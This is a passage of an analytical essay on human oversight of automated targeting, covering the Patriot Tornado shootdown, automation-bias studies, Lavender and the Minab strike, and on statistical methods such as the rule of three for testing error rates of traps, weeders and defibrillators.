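Confirming the target may be a small part of the work of choosing it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO forces choose targets, based on courses and exercises Ekelhof attended and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The forces follow a six-phase cycle that starts with political and military objectives and produces a ranked list of targets well before anyone fires. Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout this cycle, and estimates that intelligence staff do 85–90% of the targeting. An officer who approves a strike at the end depends heavily on the file that those staff have built.

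### What the person needs

A person can supply facts that the machine's sensors don't measure, such as which crop the farmer sowed or whether troops have left a hotel. A person can also decide that a picture makes no sense and ask for another.

To do any of this, the reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence and to get more if it is unclear. Some of that evidence has to come from outside the machine. If the screen shows only a label and a score, the reviewer can only agree or guess. The reviewer must also be free to refuse. A soldier is not free to refuse in practice if superiors expect a certain number of approvals a day, or require a justification for every refusal but not for approvals.

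### A Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, near the start of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radar transmitters, coming straight at them. They sent the object an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile.

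The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the inquiry calls them "very broad". The Tornado matched these criteria as it began its descent towards the base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

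The Tornado was flying a path that met the criteria, and it was silent. Even a perfect radar would have produced the same symbol, so part of the fault lay in the target definition.

The human check failed too, for reasons that the inquiry sets out in some detail. The crew's own test was the IFF signal, but a missing reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so silence gave them little new information. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted signal but did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. (If the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power, it might not have answered that one either, but the inquiry still counts the missing codes as a contributory factor.)

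Better evidence was available elsewhere, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms.

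The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. The British and American findings are compatible, because a crew can correctly follow inadequate rules.

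A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but if the missile had been real, the same minute's delay could have killed them, so it is hard to rely on scepticism alone. Tighter criteria would have kept the symbol off the screen, at some risk of missing an unexpected type of missile. Besides the Tornado, the AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists another case, in which a Patriot system misclassified a US Navy aircraft and the pilot died after someone approved the launch.

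### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both in 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

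In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. That figure overstates distrust of the software because it includes people who simply felt sure of their first answer.

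The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively. This is a sensible reason to trust advice, and the comparison group showed almost no such difference. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results but could not test this. The cadets were students rather than officers several weeks into a war, and no lives depended on their answers.

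An experiment with a drone simulator gave much worse results. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people in virtual-reality headsets classify objects on the ground in poor visibility. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for a non-target, and people had 2.5 seconds to answer. They knew that the AI made mistakes. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 87–90% of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% if the marker appeared at once, about the same as guessing, and to 61.1% if it appeared after a delay.

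Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view first. The instant assistant was also less accurate, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of speed and accuracy. But their interpretation fits the West Point results, since the cadets had to commit themselves before they received any advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also summarises earlier work that fits it. Asking people to decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, while showing a confidence score or an explanation did not reliably help and sometimes made over-reliance worse.

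Expertise gives some protection against automation bias. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which concerns decisions about teaching, tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks like their own work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. A military analyst is an expert with a stake in the answer, but may also face fatigue and pressure to finish quickly.

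People can also trust a machine too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, although it also cites physicians who changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew introduced the error by overriding it.

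People and machines working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, according to *Human-AI Complementarity*. Working together is more likely to help if the people are better at the task than the machine, if the machine does only part of the task, or if the people have learned where each side is weak. Suppose a machine errs on 10 cases in 100 and a person errs on 20, but never on the same ones. If every disagreement leads to a closer check that finds the right answer, the pair makes no errors. If the person defers to the machine whenever they disagree, the pair makes the same 10 errors as the machine alone.

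Baker and colleagues do report one combination that was more accurate than people's answers alone. In simulated teams of four facing wrong, delayed advice, adding a computer's reading of the operators' brain signals to their button presses raised accuracy from 85.9% to 92.8%. Nobody has yet tried this with a live team.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza as potential bombing targets. The Guardian published a parallel account. Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. Most of what the public knows about how officers used it comes from unnamed intelligence officers.

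Those officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024), which repeated the account, could not verify it. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male, and called this review a "rubber stamp".

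The Israeli military disputes this. It told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and operatives. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports that the military describes the software as a tool for managing intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it rejects "outright" the charge of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

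The reports don't define the 10% error rate, but it likely means that about one listed person in ten was not a militant. If so, the full list of 37,000 would have contained some 3,700 such people. The rate can't be the false positive rate for the whole population, because about two million people live in Gaza, and wrongly flagging 10% of the civilians would have produced a list several times longer. Nobody has shown how many of the listed people the military attacked, so the 3,700 figure is not a count of deaths.

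If the account of the check is accurate, it could remove women whom Lavender had listed by mistake but would leave every wrongly listed man. A man's sex doesn't show whether he is a lawful target. RUSI suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue are likely reasons for hurried checks. Longer checks were probably feasible. One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and fifty analysts could review them at 20 minutes each in about a month of eight-hour days. But even 20 minutes would help little if the analysts had only the data that produced the score.

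### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed much of a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, Egypt Independent reports. In July the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released its findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

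The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall had separated the two since some point between 2013 and 2016. According to Air Force Times, the school had its own website and was active on social media.

Accounts of what went wrong come mostly from leaks. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems were not properly connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".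 If the sources are right, officials disregarded the software's warnings, which is the reverse of automation bias.

AI's role remains unresolved. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest, and that investigators had examined whether AI or other software was to blame. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

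Even if he is right, the decision may have added little protection. An officer who checked the proposed target against an old record of a naval base would have found a match. A recent satellite photo or the school's website would have provided independent evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) takes the reported use of outdated intelligence as a sign that the military had not taken all feasible precautions. This criticism applies whether software or an analyst first proposed the site.

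Speed makes such checks harder. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each. In practice, teams share the work and may prepare many targets before a war, but the teams are shrinking. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. At the same output, each target would get about 1% as much staff time as it did in 2003.

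Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on governments to stop using AI to recommend targets until new rules exist. It argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. A halt would not have corrected the record of the school, which could also have misled people working without AI, but it might have slowed the work enough for someone to find the analyst's note. The US military has instead tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could catch similar errors if the software compares old records with new images, but not if it consults the same records again.

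### What remains after review

Suppose a machine examines N objects with base rate b and false positive rate f, and a reviewer catches a share c of its wrong proposals. The number of wrong actions that remain is, on average,

N × (1 − b) × f × (1 − c).

Suppose a machine scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are rocket launchers. It proposes 90% of the launchers and 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles as targets, so 90 proposals are right and 99 are wrong. The reviewer also rejects 10% of the right proposals, roughly as the drone operators did. The vehicle figures are invented. The catch rates come from the two experiments, but they are only illustrative here because neither experiment tested real target proposals.

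| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong strikes | Right strikes | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| Drone operators, instant advice | 50% | 49.5 | 81 | 62% |
| Drone operators, delayed advice | 61% | 38.6 | 81 | 68% |
| Young members of the public | 82% | 17.8 | 81 | 82% |
| West Point cadets | 92% | 7.9 | 81 | 91% |

Review helps in every row, but even a reviewer as good as the cadets approves about eight wrong strikes. To approve fewer than one, a reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of the errors. If only ten of the vehicles were launchers, the cadets would still approve about eight wrong strikes and only eight right ones, so precision would fall to about 50%.

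A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently caught 61% of the 99 wrong proposals, together they would let through 15 wrong strikes, compared with 39 for one reviewer. But suppose 30 of the 99 came from out-of-date records that both reviewers trusted. Those 30 would get through even if the reviewers caught all the others, and a third person with the same records would not catch any of them. Baker and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated teams of eight. The teams reached only 74% accuracy when wrong advice appeared instantly, because the advice had misled their members in the same way.

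Improving the machine can also make the reviewer less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut the machine's false positive rate from 1% to 0.2%, so that it makes about 20 wrong proposals instead of 99. If the reviewer then catches 50% of them instead of 92%, about ten wrong strikes go ahead, up from about eight.

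## How much testing shows that wrong actions are rare enough?

Even a careful reviewer approves some wrong proposals, so the rate of wrong actions still depends on how often the machine proposes them. The best possible trial result is a long run of encounters without a wrong action. Such a run puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the machine is likely to make mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the machine never makes them.

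### Three divided by n

Suppose a machine wrongly acts on a share p of the non-targets it meets, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance that it spares n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

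p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no wrong actions, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of wrong actions is below 3/n. They call this the rule of three. A machine with a higher rate would complete n trials without a wrong action less than one time in twenty.

In the first field trial of the Felixer, Moseby and colleagues recorded 1,024 non-target passes and no wrong firings, which puts the true rate below about 0.3%. The standard they had set in advance was much looser, requiring only that the trap fire in less than 5% of non-target passes. The trial would have met that standard even with 51 wrong firings, and about 60 passes without a wrong firing would have been enough to show a rate below 5%. They chose this figure to give assurance that people could safely use the trap near towns and among threatened species, but at a rate of 5% the trap would dose one in twenty threatened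 animals that walked past with poison.

When a trial includes wrong actions, a larger number replaces the 3. It is about 4.7 for one wrong action, 6.3 for two and 18.2 for eleven. The long trial in Sturt National Park had 11 wrong firings in about 16,280 non-target events, an observed rate of 0.07%. The true rate was probably below 0.11%.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no wrong action | Trials needed with one |
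|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million |

The testers have to decide before they start how many trials to run and how many wrong actions to allow. If they plan 300 trials with none allowed, but respond to a single wrong action by extending the test to 475 trials with one allowed, a machine with a true rate of 1% can pass at either point. Its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

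Good machines also fail short tests. A machine with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true error rate of about 0.035%. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer to the manufacturer and just as strict on bad machines, but it costs more.

### Was the camera model better, or lucky?

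The Felixer's camera model made no wrong firings in 601 trap-nights in Sturt. The older models made 11 in 4,723. At that rate, 601 nights would produce an average of 601 × 11/4,723, or about 1.4, wrong firings. If wrong firings happen independently, a camera model no better than the older ones would still have a probability of e^(−1.4), or about 25%, of making none. By the rule of three, the camera model's true rate could be as high as one wrong firing in 200 nights, more than twice the older rate.

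The nights that Pedler and colleagues list for each model add up to 5,324, but they give 4,642 for the whole trial. Subtracting the 1,063 nights when traps were out of order leaves 4,261, which doesn't match either. The camera model was out of order for 102 of its 601 nights, 88 of them on one unit. If we count only working nights for every model, the probability of a clean record by chance is about 23%. If the stated total is right and the older models ran for only 4,041 nights, it is about 19%, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

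The camera model would need about 1,290 nights without a wrong firing, or nine traps running for almost five months, to rule out the older models' rate. Even that figure assumes the older rate is known exactly, although the rate is based on only 11 firings. Nights are also a crude measure of testing, because most of the wrong firings were at kangaroos, and a night when no kangaroo passes hardly tests the trap. About 730 kangaroo passes without a firing would show that the camera model does better than the older traps' 0.41% on the conservative setting.

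### A limit for each protected class

The 1,024 passes in the first field trial included very different things, so the last column below applies the rule to each group separately. For small groups, it uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is too high.

| What passed | Passes | Wrong-firing rate could be as high as |
|---|---:|---:|
| Birds | 358 | 0.8% |
| Unidentified | 246 | 1.2% |
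| Vehicles | 201 | 1.5% |
| Burrowing bettongs | 165 | 1.8% |
| People | 30 | 9.5% |
| Rabbits | 16 | 17% |
| Rodents and goannas | 7 | 35% |
| Greater bilby | 1 | 95% |

The pooled limit of 0.3% holds only for the same mixture of birds, cars and animals as in the trial. Vehicles supply a fifth of the evidence for that limit, though they look nothing like a cat and there is little concern that the machine would mistake them for one. The trial provides almost no evidence about how often the machine would act wrongly on bilbies.

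Each protected class therefore needs its own limit, based on how much harm a wrong action would do, and its own sample, which can take a long time to collect. If the 0.5% limit in the Australian user guide applied to bilbies alone, a trial would need 600 bilby passes without a wrong firing. In the fenced reserve at Sturt, where bilbies live at the density that conservationists want, the traps recorded 163 passes in 384 trap-nights. At that pace, five traps would need about nine months. The traps wrongly fired on one of those 163 passes, so the true rate could be as high as 2.9%.

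If an animal passes only twice a year, no practical trial will include enough encounters to show that wrong actions are rare enough. The people responsible can then accept a looser limit on wrong actions and say so, test the machine on captive animals, or keep it out of places where the animal lives.

### Repeated passes

The rule of three assumes independent encounters. In the trial by Moseby and colleagues, two of the 20 traps recorded 280 of the 358 birds, mostly willie wagtails, quail-thrushes and magpie-larks that kept returning to stand in front of them. A wagtail that doesn't match the profile on its first visit probably won't match it on later visits. Missed targets can also cluster. The young cat that got into the reserve at Sturt walked past six times before a trap fired, and all six misses may have had a single cause, possibly that the cat was too small for the height of the sensors.

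Statisticians often allow for this by calculating an effective sample size. If each animal passes m times, and the correlation between the results of its passes is ρ, then n passes are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 50 animals make 20 passes each. If ρ is 0, the 1,000 passes count in full and a clean record puts the rate below 0.3%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 95, and the limit rises to 3.2%. If ρ is 1, only the 50 animals count, and the limit is 5.8%.

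Pictures of crops have the same problem, since neighbouring frames show the same plants in the same light. If a developer splits frames at random into training and test sets, both sets will contain nearly identical pictures, and the test score will be too high. Setting aside whole fields for testing avoids this, but then the number of fields matters more than the number of frames. If a sprayer works well in all ten test fields, up to 26% of similar fields could still cause a problem.

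### Heart rhythms to shock and rhythms to spare

Many people have seen an automated external defibrillator (AED) on the wall of a station or sports hall. A rescuer sticks its two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device reads the heart's electrical signal through them and classifies the rhythm. In most models a person then presses a button to give the shock, but some deliver it automatically.

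The main target of an automated external defibrillator (AED) is ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Shocking a heart that is still pumping blood can kill by stopping it. Failing to shock VF can also kill, because the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for each minute that VF continues, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), the American regulator's review of the Powerheart AEDs.

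In 1997 the American Heart Association published goals that divide heart rhythms into those a device should shock, those it should never shock and those where the benefit of a shock is uncertain. Each has a minimum sample size. The figure in brackets is a lower confidence limit, so testing must establish with 90% confidence that true performance is above it. The last two columns give results from real rescues between 1999 and 2016, as the manufacturer reported them to the FDA.

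| Group | Rhythm | Minimum sample | Goal for correct decisions | Powerheart sample | Powerheart result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shock | Coarse VF | 200 | 90% (87%) | 1,035 | 93% |
| Shock | Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | 75% (67%) | 58 | 97% |
| Never shock | Normal rhythm | 100 | 99% (97%) | 428 | 100% |
| Never shock | Other rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation | 30 | 95% (88%) | 965 | 96% |
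| Never shock | Asystole (a flat line) | 100 | 95% (92%) | 1,969 | 99% |
| Uncertain | Fine VF (a weaker signal) | 25 | Report only | 229 | 56% |
| Uncertain | Other ventricular tachycardia | 25 | Report only | 9 | 100% |

Normal rhythm has the strictest goal. At 90% confidence, the rule of three becomes 2.3/n, so 100 readings with no wrong shocks give a lower limit of 97.7%, just above the required 97%. One wrong shock in 100 would lower the limit to about 96%, and the device would fail.

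Separate goals for different rhythms keep good results on flat lines from masking errors on other rhythms. Of the Powerheart's 3,362 readings in the "never shock" group, 59% were flat lines (asystole). If it had wrongly shocked 21 of the 428 normal rhythms, or 5%, and made no other mistake, its pooled specificity would still have been 99.4%.

The "report only" rows suit cases where experts don't agree on the right action. The manufacturer has to publish what the device does in these cases, but no result counts as a pass or a fail. A weeding company could likewise publish what its machine does to seedlings too small for specialists to identify, instead of dropping them from the test.

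The rescuer also supplies part of the target definition. The Powerheart is for people who are unresponsive, not breathing normally and without a pulse, so the classifier should seldom have to assess a healthy heart. The goals still require the device not to shock healthy hearts, in case the rescuer is wrong.

### What the standards have kept

The international defibrillator standard, IEC 60601-2-4, keeps the 90% and 75% goals for coarse VF and rapid ventricular tachycardia. But it pools all the rhythms that a device should not shock, and requires the device to leave at least 95% of them alone. A device could meet that requirement while wrongly shocking several per cent of normal rhythms, so the 1997 goals remain the better model for other machines.

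A 2019 amendment covers the period after chest compressions, which distort the signal. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 60601-2-4:2011/A1:2019* (2019), the device must interpret the rhythm correctly 20 seconds after the minimum interval for compressions. DIN's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) shows that a second amendment was still a draft in the summer of 2026. Its stated purpose, in SIST's *Medical electrical equipment* (2025), is to align the standard with newer general rules for medical devices.

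Researchers also still use the 1997 goals. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal Prior to AED Shock* applies them to its test results for software that cleans up the distorted signal. When two classifications of the same reading disagree, it leaves that reading out of the error rates and reports the share of such readings separately.

### Recent devices

*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) reports on 285 patients whom Paris firefighters treated with an AED that can analyze heart rhythm during chest compressions. If the device detects a shockable rhythm, the rescuers pause compressions and it takes a five-second reading before advising a shock.

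The first reading misclassified 72 of 535 flat lines as rhythms that needed a shock, so only 86.5% were right, well below the 95% goal. The second reading corrected all 72. Among 930 other rhythms that should not be shocked, the first reading made 45 mistakes and the second corrected 42. A mistake in the first reading interrupts compressions for about ten seconds, which harms the patient, but much less than a wrong shock would. Other machines could also use a loose threshold for checking again and a strict one for acting.

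Over all its readings, including those without compressions, the device made the right decision for 94.9% of VF, 99.7% of flat lines and 99.3% of the other abnormal rhythms that should not be shocked. It also correctly withheld a shock for all 16 normal rhythms, which came from only 12 patients. Didon and colleagues list a lower confidence limit of 100% for these, which no finite sample can support. Correct decisions on 16 independent readings would give a limit of about 87%, and on 12 about 83%. Their method allows for repeated readings of the same patient, but it presumably estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, which is zero when every decision is correct.

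ZOLL, another manufacturer, calculates the limit more sensibly in the manual for its AED Plus. The device correctly classified all 14 flat lines in testing, but the lower limit is 80.7%, which falls short of the required 92%. It also correctly classified all 229 normal rhythms, for which the lower limit is 98.7%.

Children are harder to test. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, studied cardiac arrests in Paris among patients under 18. The devices wrongly advised a shock in three of 1,515 readings, or 0.2%. All three errors occurred among the 416 abnormal rhythms that weren't flat lines, a rate of 0.7%. In each case, one part of the heartbeat signal was so tall that the software counted every beat twice. The study had only 73 readings of coarse VF and six of rapid ventricular tachycardia, and the devices missed four of those six. No limits exist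 specifically for children, so Menant and colleagues used the adult ones.

Rapid ventricular tachycardia is scarce in adults too. *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* found 18 cases among 13,570 recordings from more than 2,500 patients. At that rate, finding the required 50 would take about 37,700 recordings. The study also treated multiple recordings from the same patient as independent, which it lists as a limitation. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* was stricter, using at most one recording from each stretch of unchanged rhythm.

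Schiller Médical makes the Paris devices and employs some of the researchers in both Paris studies. The Powerheart figures also come from the manufacturer. Similar results from several companies' devices make the figures more believable, but buyers of a new kind of machine have good reason to ask for independent tests.

### Trials without force

Part of the evidence for the Powerheart came from the first phase of a trial, in which the device was attached to patients and detected heart rhythms but delivered no shocks. Doctors could compare its decisions with the recorded signals, and a mistake did no harm. In the second phase, the device could also give shocks. Over both phases, it detected all 92 episodes that needed a shock and raised six false alarms in 1,071 other cases.

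For most of these machines, a trial without force is the best way to estimate the rate of wrong actions, because the machine encounters real animals, weeds or vehicles in their natural proportions, at the place where people intend to use it. But somebody has to identify each object. In the first Felixer field trial, people could not identify 246 of the 1,024 non-target objects from the photographs, so almost a quarter of the non-target records can't be used to estimate the error rate for any particular species.

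The machine's own log can also be incomplete. Moseby and colleagues set a separate camera opposite each trap, and these cameras recorded ten cats that the traps had not, apparently because the cats approached but avoided walking in front of the traps. The separate cameras recorded only 19 of the 44 cat visits that the traps' own cameras picked up, so combining both records gives a better count than using either alone.

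Testing with the actuator disabled can't reveal the actuator's faults. In one part of the Sturt trial, the traps fired on 190 cats, and at least 24 of those firings didn't kill the cat. In 18 cases, staff had not loaded enough poison capsules, so the trap made a loud noise and released nothing. One collared cat that this happened to lived for at least another nine months and was often close to traps, but none photographed it again. A trial with the traps disabled would not have frightened the cat, so it would not have shown that this could happen.

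Such a trial can also overstate precision, because cats that an armed trap would have killed keep walking past, and each pass counts as another correct decision.

### Records of what the actuator did

Dye, photographs or video can show what the machine physically hit, as the blue dye did in the See & Spray trial. They reveal errors that a perfect classifier would not prevent, such as a nozzle that opens late or a gripper that takes two objects at once.

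A record of the machine's actions is enough to calculate precision. If an inspector examines 300 randomly chosen laser shots and finds no dead crop plants, fewer than about 1% of all shots are hitting the crop. To calculate sensitivity, somebody must also find the targets that the machine missed, as the See & Spray team did by marking weeds before the sprayer arrived. Specificity requires a count of the things the machine correctly left alone.

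Photographing every action takes few enough resources to continue after the trial ends. Inspectors can then notice when wrong actions become more common, though if the actions are irreversible, they will notice this only after some harm has occurred.

### Deliberately hard tests

Most cases in ordinary testing are easy. Suppose 1% of passing kangaroos move slowly on all fours, and a trap fires on 20% of those but never on the others. The overall rate is 0.2%, so an ordinary trial would record about one wrong firing per 500 kangaroo passes. A test that used only slow kangaroos would record about one per five passes.

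Testers can collect such cases from past mistakes and from knowledge of the sensor. These might be crouching dogs and hares for a Felixer, and crop seedlings that look like weeds for a sprayer. A documented AED error shows how specific a hard case may have to be. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator*, describe a 47-year-old man whose heart's upper chambers were fibrillating while the lower ones beat only occasionally. The device first classified his rhythm, correctly, as one that should not be shocked. Then the lower chambers stopped beating during the analysis, leaving only small waves from the upper chambers, which the device classified as ventricular fibrillation. A test set with hundreds of ordinary cases of atrial fibrillation might not include such a pause.

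The error rate on a hard test doesn't predict the rate in use, because the test rate depends on how many hard cases the testers included. If they know from a separate survey how common each kind of case is in use, they can multiply each kind's error rate by its share of cases and add the results, as in the earlier formula for species. Hard tests also miss problems that nobody has thought of, so they can supplement a field trial but can't replace it.

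### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The methods above test a threshold that someone has already chosen. Conformal risk control uses test data to choose one, with a guarantee on its average error. Take n encounters with non-targets and let k be the number that the machine would wrongly act on at a given threshold. To keep the average rate of wrong actions at or below a limit α, the developer picks the lowest threshold for which

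(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 counts the next encounter as a wrong action, which is the worst case. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as strict as one that would limit wrong actions to a share α of all n + 1 encounters. The next encounter is equally likely to be any of these, so the chance that it results in a wrong action is at most α.

With 999 non-target passes and a limit of 1%, conformal risk control would let the developer accept up to nine wrong actions. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold fixed in advance has a wrong-action rate below 1%, the developer could accept only four. Conformal risk control is more lenient because it guarantees an average rate over many machines set up this way. Nearly half of those machines could have a true rate somewhat above 1%, balanced by others below it. That may suit a company with thousands of sprayers, but it is less reassuring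 to someone who lives beside one of them.

The guarantee holds only if the next encounter comes from the same mixture as the test data. Moving a trap from the desert to Tasmania breaks this condition, and so does testing on many passes by a few animals. A change in the number of cats doesn't break it if the data include only non-targets and the mix of non-targets stays the same. The method also requires that raising the threshold never increases the error. The rate of wrong actions meets this requirement, but precision may not, because a stricter threshold can lose more true targets than false ones.

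The average also covers all non-targets together, so a machine could stay within the limit while often hitting one rare species. Developers can run the calculation separately for each protected class and use the strictest resulting threshold. They need at least 99 examples of each class for a 1% limit and at least 999 for a 0.1% limit.

### The safety case

Some limits are too strict for any trial to verify directly. To show that a laser weeder would fire at fewer than one person in a million encounters, testers would need three million encounters with people in which it never fired at anyone. A safety case is a written argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

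Suppose someone gets through the fence around the weeder on fewer than one day in 1,000, and a floor scanner fails to cut the laser's power on fewer than one such entry in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both will happen on fewer than one day in a million. Testers could support each claim with about 3,000 trials without a failure. But a storm might knock down the fence and also cover the scanner in mud, so the failures may not be independent. A good safety case would state the assumption of independence and what the farmer must do after a storm.

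For a Felixer in bilby country, the argument might combine the chance of a wrong firing with the chance that the firing kills a bilby. Pedler and colleagues calculate that the LD50 for an average adult bilby is one and a half cartridges of poison. One cartridge would therefore kill fewer than half of such adults, but some could still die, and a young bilby could die from less. The argument would need either evidence on how much gel bilbies lick off or a lower limit on wrong firings.

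Writing out the whole argument can expose gaps that classifier tests leave. The manufacturer of the Powerheart defibrillator examined 19 deaths reported between January 2014 and August 2016. It attributed 11 to rescuers not properly peeling the backing off the pads, five to rescuers pressing the shock button before it flashed, three to damaged speakers, and none to a misread rhythm. In usability tests, all 15 people who tried one model delivered a shock, but by the exact form of the rule of three, up to 18% of similar users might fail. The FDA notes that the test groups were too small for statistical conclusions.

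The company that wants to sell a machine usually writes its safety case, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. An outside reviewer can help by trying to show that a claim is false. Setting out a claim in a diagram doesn't make it stronger if it rests only on the opinion of the machine's engineers.

### Testing again after an update

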